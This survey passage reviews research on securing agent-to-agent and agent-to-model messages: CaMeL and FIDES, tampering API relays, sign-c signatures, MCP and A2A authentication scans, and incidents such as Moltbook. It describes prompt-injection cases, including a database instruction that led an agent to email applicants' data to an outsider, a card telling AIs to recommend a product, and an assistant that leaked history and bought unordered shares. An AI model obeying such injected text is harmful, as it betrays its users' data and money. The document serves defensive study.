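Checks like these need access to the prices and limits they compare. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a short mathematical proof to an action, so that the receiver can verify that it obeys an agreed rule without seeing all the data. Someone writes the rule as a logical formula. A compiler then turns the formula into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false:

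| Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| s equals t | (s − t)² |
| P and Q | P + Q |
| P or Q | P × Q |
| A number is within a range | 0 if it is, 1 if not |

Suppose that Alice approved exactly 120 dollars on order 81, and that the rule requires a request to match her approval. For an amount a and an order number o, the rule becomes

$$(a-120)^2+(o-81)^2=0.$$

The genuine request gives 0. Changing the amount to 1,200 gives 1,080², or 1,166,400, so the request breaks the rule. Squares are never negative, so one error cannot cancel out another.

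The certificate names the rule and the action and contains a proof, π, of the statement

$$\exists w.\; R(\text{public data}, w)=0.$$

R is the compiled rule and w is data that A may keep private. B checks π with an approved key, so it does not have to trust A or repeat the calculation.

Such a formula can compare numbers, apply a condition to every row of a table, and describe calculations that build on earlier results. The shop could require that a refund not exceed the price paid, that the refunds on an order add up to no more than its total, or that every refund in a batch have an approval number from a given list. It could not require that the customer be honest or the damage serious unless it first defined honesty and seriousness in terms a program can measure.

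For a single refund, B can check 120 against a limit itself, so it doesn't need a certificate. A certificate is more useful when B is not allowed to see the underlying data, for example when a supplier's agent must show that an invoice complies with a confidential contract. False data can still pass, as with the zero-knowledge proofs in the Orange design. Unless the formula checks Alice's signature, it also gives zero for an approval that A made up.

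A certificate proves that an action satisfies a formula, but not that the formula was a good policy. Gabbay calls this remaining problem the specification gap. Gabbay also leaves policy templates and benchmarks for future work and gives no measurements of how long a realistic proof would take.

### Limiting what a message can cause

When B cannot check a claim, it can still limit what actions the claim can cause. CaMeL, a 2025 design, does this by dividing an agent's work between two models. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the first model sees only the user's request and writes a program listing the steps. The second reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the security policies. An instruction in an email can still distort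 a summary, but it cannot add a refund to the program.

The usual test for such designs is *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's prompt injection attacks with comparable task performance.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from two pieces gets the stricter version of each label, so one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. Before a tool call, ordinary code enforces two rules. Untrusted text may not trigger a consequential action, and data may go only to people allowed to read it.

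Under these rules, an agent that reads even one untrusted email could do little afterwards. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables that the main model can pass on without reading. If the main model needs a fact from a variable, a second model without tools can read it and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The answer may be wrong, but it cannot contain an instruction. The tests did not use this fixed format because few of the tasks needed it.

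With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with the rules turned off, and none against FIDES with the rules on. The same rules also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent. What FIDES adds is that it usually completes more work while following them, as these completion rates without an attack show:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
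|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Better models lose fewer tasks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Some of the losses are intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. A support agent that acts on complaints would face the same conflict.

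Completion rates during attacks are harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task needs, such as the bill the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task.

Peters-Gill and colleagues then found that CaMeL's guarantee does not hold for groups of agents. They asked three CaMeL agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator both handled this text as untrusted, and their programs did not change. But the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole message as its user's request. That model added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider. A signature would not have prevented this, because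 the orchestrator did send the message.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into an instruction field and a data field. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction field, and the receiver's planning model never receives the data field. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models and 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without either defence, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5, though they warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

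On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the model had to write its program before seeing the data and could not add a step later when the data required one.

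Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a later analysis of CaMeL that found the interpreter can label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined it. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter and has the same flaw. Even with a perfect interpreter, untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing steps run. If B's program refunds the order when the customer reports damage and refuses otherwise, a false report still results in a refund.

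If A and B run on separate machines, a signature would have to cover both fields and their labels. Otherwise, a relay could move a sentence from the data field to the instruction field and make the attack work again. B would also have to trust the interpreter on A's side, because an attacker who controlled A's software could put the customer's words in the instruction field and sign the result.

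## Intermediaries that are allowed to read the messages

B can verify A's signature on the refund request and still pay the wrong amount. B's harness has to send the request to a language model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The model returns a tool call, a structured instruction such as "refund 120 dollars on order 81", and the harness carries it out. If someone changes the 120 to 1,200 on the way back, B pays 1,200. A's signature does not cover the tool call, because A did not write it.

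Many agents reach their model through a relay that could make this change. Most of the evidence about authorised relays comes from these links between agents and their models, rather than from links between one agent and another.

### Two encrypted connections with a relay between them

A user sets up such a relay by entering its address in the agent's settings in place of the provider's. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent's TLS connection ends at the relay, which picks an account with a provider and opens a second TLS connection to that provider. Between the two connections, the relay holds everything in plain text, including the prompt, tool results, any passwords in them and the model's answer.

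B's harness can verify only that it is connected to the relay, even if both connections work perfectly and use mutual TLS. Unlike the faulty MIT gateway, a relay may have an operator with a reason to alter the messages.

People use relays because they can be cheaper, because one account gives access to several companies' models, or because a provider does not serve their country. Relays also buy from other relays. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets it from an aggregator that uses OpenRouter, a routing service, which forwards the request to the company that runs the model. The developer chooses only the reseller and cannot see the rest of the chain.

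In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues checked how many of the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter allow such a setup. They found that a custom address makes sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those let users enter their own credentials or address. So the setting is common, but the count does not measure how many people send their traffic through a stranger's relay. The sample also favours applications that can use a relay, because it is drawn from OpenRouter's customers.

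### What 428 relays did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and 400 free ones from public communities. They sent a coding agent's traffic through each relay, ran every returned tool call in a sandbox and recorded what it did. They also exposed working credentials to the relays to find out whether anybody would use them.

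| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Led to the use of a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to the emptying of a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* counted a relay as delivering malicious code only if it replaced a command or a software package with one that an attacker controlled.

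The rates do not describe relays in general. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) notes that the sample came from the part of the market most likely to cause trouble and left out company gateways and well-known services. Finding one bad relay out of 28 also gives only a rough estimate. Even if the 28 were a random sample, the true share of bad relays could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

The 17 are harder to interpret than the nine because a credential that passes through a chain of relays can leak at any of them, so it may not have been stolen at the relay under test. The nine may be an undercount. Two of them tampered only under certain conditions, and one of those left its first 50 requests alone. Other relays may tamper only under conditions that the tests never met.

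An honest relay can also forward its customers' traffic to a malicious one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon arrived. It included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent ran commands without asking its user first, so a malicious relay could have taken over the machine, or at least done serious damage, by altering one tool call.

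A later test found much less tampering. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, examined 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They screened 3,332 answers to harmless coding and setup questions and found no confirmed injections. If the answers were independent, the injection rate for such questions is below about 0.09% with 95% confidence.

The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues chose relays with an English website that took credit cards or PayPal, which excluded much of the market that Liu and colleagues studied. They also sent single questions instead of running an agent with real tools and credentials, so their tests would not have triggered a relay that acts only against valuable targets.

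They did find other departures from what the customer asked for. Four relays returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. These relays might be adding hidden instructions to each request or just counting tokens differently, and the customer cannot tell which.

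Answers also differed measurably from the official model's at seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten others. Some relays may be substituting cheaper models, but a changed setting or instruction could have the same effect. The test can also miss substitution. It flagged only 4% of simulations in which a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers were replaced with those of the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

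### One changed field

Luo and colleagues measured what a relay can do by changing a single field after the model has answered. They ran five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, through their own copy of new-api, a popular open-source relay. The relay always changed a field that triggers an action, such as a file edit.

The most realistic test used bug reports from Django, a widely used web framework. The agent had to fix the bug, and the relay altered the fix to introduce a security hole. The public tests check whether the program works, so they can pass even when the fix contains the hole. A separate security check, which the agent never saw, tested for the hole.

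The security check failed in 69.0% of the tampered runs, compared with 10.5% of honest ones. According to the paper's introduction, the public tests still passed when this happened, but in its results they passed in only 51.7% of the tampered runs. So between about 21% and 52% of the tampered runs must have passed the public tests but failed the security check. That is still bad, because a developer would probably accept most of those fixes.

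The result is clearer on APPS, a collection of short programming problems, with 100 problems per model. With tampering, the share of solutions that passed the public tests fell only slightly, from 65.4% to 62.4%. Of the solutions that passed, 99.7% contained the relay's change.

In the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers agents with other jobs, the relay redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks on average, while the better of two kinds of prompt injection did so in 42.6%. Luo and colleagues note that these figures are not directly comparable. A prompt injection works only if the model follows it, whereas the relay changes the model's output after it is written. Training a model to resist manipulation therefore does not help against the relay.

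Even CaMeL offers limited protection, because the program its planning model writes also comes back through the relay. On AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, tampering succeeded 50.1% of the time with CaMeL and 74.6% without it, and task completion with CaMeL was only 37.9%.

Software that looks for suspicious tool calls did no better. The best detector caught 30% of the changes on APPS and 9% on Django at a false alarm rate of 5%. Liu and colleagues had more success with a filter that allows only approved download sites and software packages. It blocked every malicious sample in a synthetic test with 1% false alarms, but an attacker who knew how it worked got past it every time. These tools can only check the content of the tool call, because they have no original to compare it with, and a refund of 1,200 dollars may look normal.

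### Signing the tool call at its source

The defence that Luo and colleagues propose, sign-c, gives the agent something to compare. It adds a gateway on the provider's side and a small local program, the shim, next to the agent. In B's case it would work like this:

1. *Pinning:* before any traffic flows, the shim receives the provider's public key and a rule that every answer from this provider must carry a signature.
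2. *Request:* the shim signs B's request and sends it through the relay. The gateway checks that signature before the model sees the request.
3. *Selection:* the model answers, and the gateway picks out the parts that trigger actions. These are the identifier, name and arguments of each tool call, in order, and the field that gives the reason why the model stopped.
4. *Canonical form:* the gateway writes those parts in one fixed format, so it doesn't matter if the relay later reorders fields or adds spaces.
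5. *Signature:* the gateway signs the result together with details of the conversation.
6. *Check:* the shim repeats steps 3 and 4 on the answer it receives. It passes the answer to B's harness only if everything matches the signature.

The signature covers

$$b=\langle s,\;t,\;H(\kappa(q)),\;H(\kappa(c))\rangle.$$

Here s is the session and t the turn within it, q is the request, c is the part of the answer that triggers actions, κ puts each into canonical form, and H is a hash function. If the relay changes 120 to 1,200, the last hash no longer matches. If it resends yesterday's answer, the session or the turn is wrong.

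Without a hash of the request in the signed answer, the relay could change the request undetected, for example by adding a sentence that tells the model to refund 1,200 dollars. The provider would then sign its answer to the altered request. This is a pre-signing injection carried out by the relay, and in the tests on ASB, changing the request redirected undefended agents in 98.9% of tasks. Liu and colleagues propose a signature that covers the model's name, the tool call, the reason for stopping and a nonce from the client. As *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes it, this signature does not cover the request, so it would need the hash as well.

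A relay cannot forge a signature, but it can delete one, and a shim that treated unsigned answers as normal would then accept anything the relay sent. Pinning prevents this by making the shim treat a missing signature like a wrong one. The relay can still refuse to forward the answer, but B will notice.

The shim has to get the key and the rule by a path the relay does not control. It can fetch them directly from the provider or receive them with its signed installation file. If the relay's operator also supplies the shim, neither the key nor the rule provides much protection.

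A MAC would be less practical here because the provider would have to deliver a separate secret to every customer without the relay learning it.

In the tests, sign-c rejected every tampered answer, including 353 from APPS and 58 from Django. As with the signed manifests of Chen and colleagues, this follows from the design. It was less certain that honest answers would get through, but the shim wrongly rejected none of 694 on AgentDojo. However, the relay in those tests only reordered fields and changed spacing. I expect trouble with answers that arrive in pieces and need reassembly, and with relays that translate between two providers' formats, but the tests did not cover either case.

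The median overhead was 2.97 milliseconds per call. That is 0.0167% of the time the model took to answer, which is small partly because the model took almost 18 seconds.

### How email handles the same problem

For decades, email has passed through relays that can read the messages. Luo and colleagues modelled sign-c on email's solution, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The sender's mail server signs the body and selected header lines of each message. It publishes its public key in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names, where the receiving server looks it up.

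*KeyForge* (2019) explains why encrypted connections between mail servers are not enough. Many organisations route mail through an outside spam-filtering company. They let it hold messages back but do not trust it to leave the text unchanged. Of 31,615 popular domains that receive mail, 22% used such a company. The receiver may also have no way to contact the original sender, so the proof has to travel with the message. Both points apply to agents that communicate through queues.

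DKIM signs an email's text because the text is the message, while sign-c signs the tool call, which is the important part, and leaves the model's prose unsigned because relays often reformat it. The two schemes also treat missing signatures differently. Plenty of legitimate email has no DKIM signature, and a separate standard, DMARC, lets a domain owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails the checks. In sign-c, the pinned rule serves that purpose from the start.

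DKIM's main practical weakness is that a harmless change, such as a line that a mailing list adds at the bottom of a message, can make the signature fail. The IETF is preparing a successor, DKIM2. Under the draft, a server that changes a message must record the change and add its own signature. The receiver can then undo the recorded changes and check the original signature (Clayton, 2026, *DKIM2 Signatures*). A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Malicious Modification* concedes that a server can still make a harmful change and sign it, but receivers will know which server made it.

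For agents, this would suit a relay that adds a note or converts a format. It would work poorly for a summariser, because B would need the full original to undo a summary.

### What the provider's signature leaves open

The greatest obstacle is that providers have to take part. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026), an August proposal for signing model answers, still described them as arriving with no way to establish which model had produced them.

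A signature also doesn't keep secrets, because a relay can copy a password without changing the message. Signing alone would not have stopped the 17 relays in the credential test. sign-c therefore has an optional layer that encrypts the body of each message between the shim and the gateway, leaving readable only what the relay needs for routing. This should also protect the unsigned prose from tampering, since that kind of encryption detects changes.

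A less obvious gap is that the signature may still be valid if a relay sends B's request to a cheaper model from the same provider. This is because the signed string does not include the model's name, and a provider may use one key for all its models. The signed request would have to include the model's name to catch the swap. If the relay sends the request to another provider, the key will not match.

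The provider's signature, like A's, does not make the content true. If a customer falsely claims in an email that a manager approved the refund, and B's model makes a tool call based on that claim, the gateway will sign the call like any other.

A relay can also be built to prevent its operator from reading or changing the messages, without the provider's involvement. In AEGIS, the design by Xie and colleagues, the part of the relay that handles plain text runs inside a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The enclave's hardware produces a signed hash of the program running in it, and the agent's software sends its request only if this hash matches the one it expects.

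That program has 851 lines of code, which is short enough for a customer to have audited, and it adds about six milliseconds per request. It also hides passwords from the operator, and it can only forward messages to destinations fixed in the program, so the relay cannot pass them on to another reseller. But the relay's operator has to adopt it, and everyone has to trust the hardware. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the processor and assume the model itself works as intended.

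### Relays between two agents

A relay between A and B, such as a message broker or a company gateway, has the same powers as a relay between B and its model. The measured rates do not apply to relays between agents, because cheap resellers of model access are a different business from message brokers. But the experiments show what a dishonest relay could do by changing a single field.

Signing is easier in this case because the shop controls A's harness, which creates the handoff, so no outside company has to cooperate. B needs A's public key and a firm rule to reject unsigned handoffs.

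The difficulty is deciding what to sign. sign-c can leave the prose unsigned because a harness acts on the tool call. In a handoff, B's model reads the prose and acts on it, so A has to sign all of it and the relay has to pass it on unchanged. sign-c would cover this text between A's model and A's harness if the model sends it through a messaging tool, because the text is then an argument of a tool call. It would not cover an ordinary reply that the harness forwards.

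Without that protection, a relay on A's model link can change a message before A signs it. For example, A's model writes "Refund 120 dollars", the relay changes the amount to 1,200, and A's harness signs the altered message. B then receives a fresh, correctly signed request for the wrong amount. A shop that signs every handoff but buys model access from an unknown reseller is exposed to this attack.

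B can catch altered values with a simple check in ordinary code. Its harness already holds A's signed request, so it can compare the order number and amount in the tool call with those A signed. If B's relay has changed 120 to 1,200, the amounts won't match and the harness can refuse to pay. This only works if A sends the amount as a separate field, and it doesn't help if the amount was already wrong when A signed it.

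## Authentication in deployed agent systems and what incidents show

Signatures protect the shop only if its developers use them. Researchers have measured part of what developers do, mostly by scanning the internet for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A scan can show whether a server accepts requests without authentication, but not whether two agents sign the messages they exchange.

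### How many MCP servers ask for a login

The best figures come from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 possible servers from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and sent each one the greeting that opens an MCP session. A total of 7,973 servers gave a valid answer. The study, from May 2026, sorts them by what they require:

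| Requirement | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

With OAuth, a user logs in and approves access, and the client then receives a token. A fixed token or API key is more like a password that somebody pastes into a settings file. Neither method protects the text of a request.

Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, which makes the 40% less alarming. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone could look up more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

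Requiring OAuth does not make a server safe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that require it and found at least one flaw in each. The most common type, found in 96.6% of them, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself as a client without anyone's approval. The 119 servers are not a random sample, because all of them allow this kind of registration and the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls.

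For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414. Of those tested, 91.8% had no OAuth, though a server without OAuth may still require a key. The comparable share in the larger study is about 70%. Padilla also left out servers that answered the first greeting with an authentication error, which removed many of the protected ones. In one of the four scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, so such counts go out of date quickly.

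Four other counts come from security companies: a Bitsight scan reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, and TrendAI's *MCP Security*.

| Source | Date | Sample and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | 1,862 servers found through Shodan, 119 of them checked by hand | All 119 listed their tools without a login |
| Bitsight, in SiliconANGLE | December 2025 | Search for exposed servers | About 1,000 had no authorisation controls |
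| Censys | 28 April 2026 | Its own internet scan, without running any tools | 12,520 reachable services, with no figure for logins |
| TrendAI | Undated | Search for exposed servers | 492 had neither client authentication nor encryption |

These totals do not form a trend because each company searched differently. The Censys total passed 21,000 eight days later, probably in part because the company had only started scanning on 24 April. A server that lists its tools to anyone may still refuse to run them. The 492 servers are the most relevant to tampering because they lack encryption.

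### Agent cards and signed requests

Far fewer agents advertise themselves through A2A. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) requested an agent card at the standard address on each of 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web crawl and found 310 valid cards. They probably missed agents on subdomains and could not see agents inside company networks.

The study does not count how many cards carry a signature or require a login. The only statement on signing comes from AgentLair (2026), a company that publishes a tool for auditing cards, which writes that most cards declare bearer tokens and almost none are signed. *I audited 18 A2A agent cards. 17 graded F*, the same company's audit by Pico, covered only 18 cards and failed every one except the company's own. This evidence is weak, though it is consistent with signing being optional.

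Signing a card would not make its contents true. In a study by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, two people read all 310 cards and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contains an instruction to AI systems that a product called Einstein "should be the top recommendation" among crypto agents.

A language model can screen cards for such text, but the results depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, along with 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, but also 45.7% of the harmless cards.

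No published study has measured how many agents sign individual messages. A2A messages currently have no integrity fields, as Chen and colleagues note, so researchers would have no standard field to look for. If two companies have added their own signatures, an outside scan will not detect them.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a count of authentication in deployed agents. Of the 30 agents it documents, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its HTTP requests, and it does so to identify itself to websites. Six of the 30, all enterprise platforms, support A2A.

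Websites have started to check signatures on agents' requests. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, which checks these signatures against registered public keys, and a Cloudflare programme that recognises signed agents. It also points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity. The website can therefore verify whose key signed a request, but not whether a model wrote it.

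### What the guidance asks for

Professional guidance goes well beyond these measurements. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks, included "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" as ASI07 in its top ten risks for agents. Its announcement describes forged messages that misdirected whole clusters of agents. The announcement says the ten risks are not theoretical and names cases for some of them, but not for ASI07.

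*OWASP ASI07* by PointGuard AI, a company that sells protection against this risk, summarizes the entry and recommends mutual authentication, signed messages, nonces and signed agent cards. Aikido, another security company, also includes in the risk messages that nobody has "semantically validated", a check that a signature cannot perform.

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* tells developers to sign messages as well as encrypt connections, because TLS does not protect messages waiting in a queue. Any message that fails the signature check should be rejected before the agent processes it. For direct messages between agents in one trust zone (a group of agents that trust each other), AWS considers TLS with a login typically sufficient.

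Censys' *Unauthenticated Message Queues are a Problem* describes internal messaging systems that companies have exposed to the public internet, often by accident. If agents used such a queue without signing their messages, a stranger who could write to it could send them handoffs.

The AWS advice has two gaps. It says a signature proves which specific agent sent a message, but it recommends one signing key pair per trust zone, which several agents may share. The listed steps also omit a nonce, a timestamp and the receiver's name, so even if a developer followed them exactly, an attacker could still replay or redirect messages.

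RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* is less useful than its title suggests. It takes six principles from a software consultancy, one of which is that nobody should be able to alter messages in transit. It mostly recommends products for logins, mutual TLS, key storage and data quality, and it doesn't explain how to sign a message.

NIST, the US standards agency, is still deciding what its work on agent identity and authorization will cover. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The standards they list deal with identities and permissions, and none is a format for signing messages. Their first project would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, although signatures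 are especially useful between organisations that do not trust each other.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and asks for more, but has no guideline yet. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

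### Cases by point of failure

| Case | What failed | Real or demonstration | What signing each message would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open customer database on an MCP server | No login | Real exposure, found by researchers | Prevented it, if the server accepted only known keys, but a login would have been enough |
| Agents' access tokens at Moltbook | Exposed credentials | Real exposure, found by researchers | Prevented most impersonation, if the signing keys were stored elsewhere |
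| Editable posts at Moltbook | Anyone could write to the database | Real exposure, tested by researchers | Revealed the changes |
| Einstein agent card | The publisher's own text | Real card | Made no difference |
| Research assistant on A2A | Hostile agent in a valid session | Demonstration | Made no difference |
| Energy application on Amazon Bedrock | Legitimate user misled the agents | Demonstration | Made no difference |

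Fortune (2026) reports that in early 2026 anyone on the internet could read from and write to the core systems of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and that the exposed data included API keys for 1.5 million agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by Wiz, the security company that found the problem, explains that anyone with these keys could post and send messages as any agent on the site. Wiz's findings are not evidence that an attacker actually did this.

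Signed posts would have stopped most of this impersonation if each agent's private key had stayed on its owner's machine. A thief with a stolen API key could have logged in but could not have signed a post as that agent. If Moltbook had kept the signing keys in the same database, the thief could have stolen those and signed posts too. Readers would also have needed a source of public keys outside that database.

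Wiz could still change existing posts after a first fix, according to Neowin. Other agents read those posts, so an attacker could have inserted a prompt injection into a post by an agent they already followed. If the author had signed the post, the signature would not have matched the edited text. Protecting the 4,060 private conversations in the database would have required encryption.

Aviatrix reports that Moltbook then reset every agent's API key. Moltbook could do this alone because it issued and checked all the keys. But some of the private messages contained OpenAI API keys, which Moltbook could not cancel.

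Signing keys can be harder to revoke. If the shop discovers that someone has copied A's private key, it has to tell every receiver to stop trusting the matching public key, and a receiver that misses the notice will keep accepting forgeries. The thief can also backdate forgeries, so old records signed with that key are reliable only if they have independent timestamps.

The AWS design makes this easier because a central service, KMS, holds the private keys and both makes and checks the signatures. An attacker who breaks into A can request signatures while they have access but cannot copy the key. When the shop disables the key, A can no longer sign with it, and B's checks through KMS start to fail. This also blocks legitimate messages still waiting in a queue, so A has to sign them with a new key and resend them. AWS recommends alarms for unusual signing, such as a sudden increase in volume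 or a signature from an agent that should only be checking them.

Neither of the demonstrations by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used stolen keys. In the first, a financial assistant uses A2A to ask a malicious research assistant for market news. The research assistant adds its own questions and instructions before delivering the news. In one test, the financial assistant revealed its user's earlier conversation and the tools it could use. In another, it bought 10 shares that the user had not ordered. A normal chat window would probably have shown only the news summary.

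The research assistant could have signed all of those messages. Unit 42 recommends signed agent cards, which would stop a stranger from posing as the research assistant. It acknowledges that they do not help when a trusted agent turns hostile. A better defence is to have the user confirm each purchase on a screen that the model cannot influence. Unit 42 has not seen this attack used in practice.

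The second demonstration, Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, is closer to the refund example. An ordinary user of a sample energy-management application on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building agents, persuades the supervising agent to pass his text unchanged to the agent for solar panels, which then files a false ticket requesting a refund. If the supervisor signed that message, the signature would be valid. The researchers used their own accounts and found no flaw in Bedrock. They had left its filter for prompt attacks off, and turning it on stopped all the attacks.

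### Why nobody knows how often messages are altered

None of these cases involved a stranger changing a message on its way between two agents. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, though, because an altered handoff leaves hardly any trace. If a relay changes 120 dollars to 1,200, B's log shows a normal request for 1,200 dollars. An investigator would probably suspect that A's model got the number wrong or that a customer misled it.

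Finding the real cause requires comparing what A sent with what B received. If A and B belong to different companies, each company may have a reason to blame the other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls for a shared log that reveals tampering, in which each company signs the record of what its own agents did. The signature commits the company to its account but does not prove that the action happened.

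Researchers have also mostly not looked for tampering with messages between agents. Zhou and colleagues assume that TLS is intact, and Padilla excludes interception, so neither could have found a man-in-the-middle attack. Anyone can search for an open server or database from outside, but usually only the two agents and the intermediaries between them can see a message. The clearest evidence of tampering with agent traffic is the nine relays that put malicious code into tool calls, which researchers found by sending their own traffic through relays and examining what came back.

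Wider use of signatures would help count attacks, but counting every failed check would overstate the number, because harmless reformatting also breaks a signature. Calculating an attack rate also requires the total number of messages, which incident reports do not normally include.

The shop could measure its own alteration rate with fairly little effort. A's harness would store a hash of each handoff as it leaves, B's harness would store one as it arrives, and a separate program would compare the two lists without going through the relay. If 10,000 handoffs all matched, the alteration rate for similar traffic would be below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, assuming alterations are independent. A relay that altered nothing until a valuable refund came through would violate that assumption, so the shop would have to keep the comparison running.
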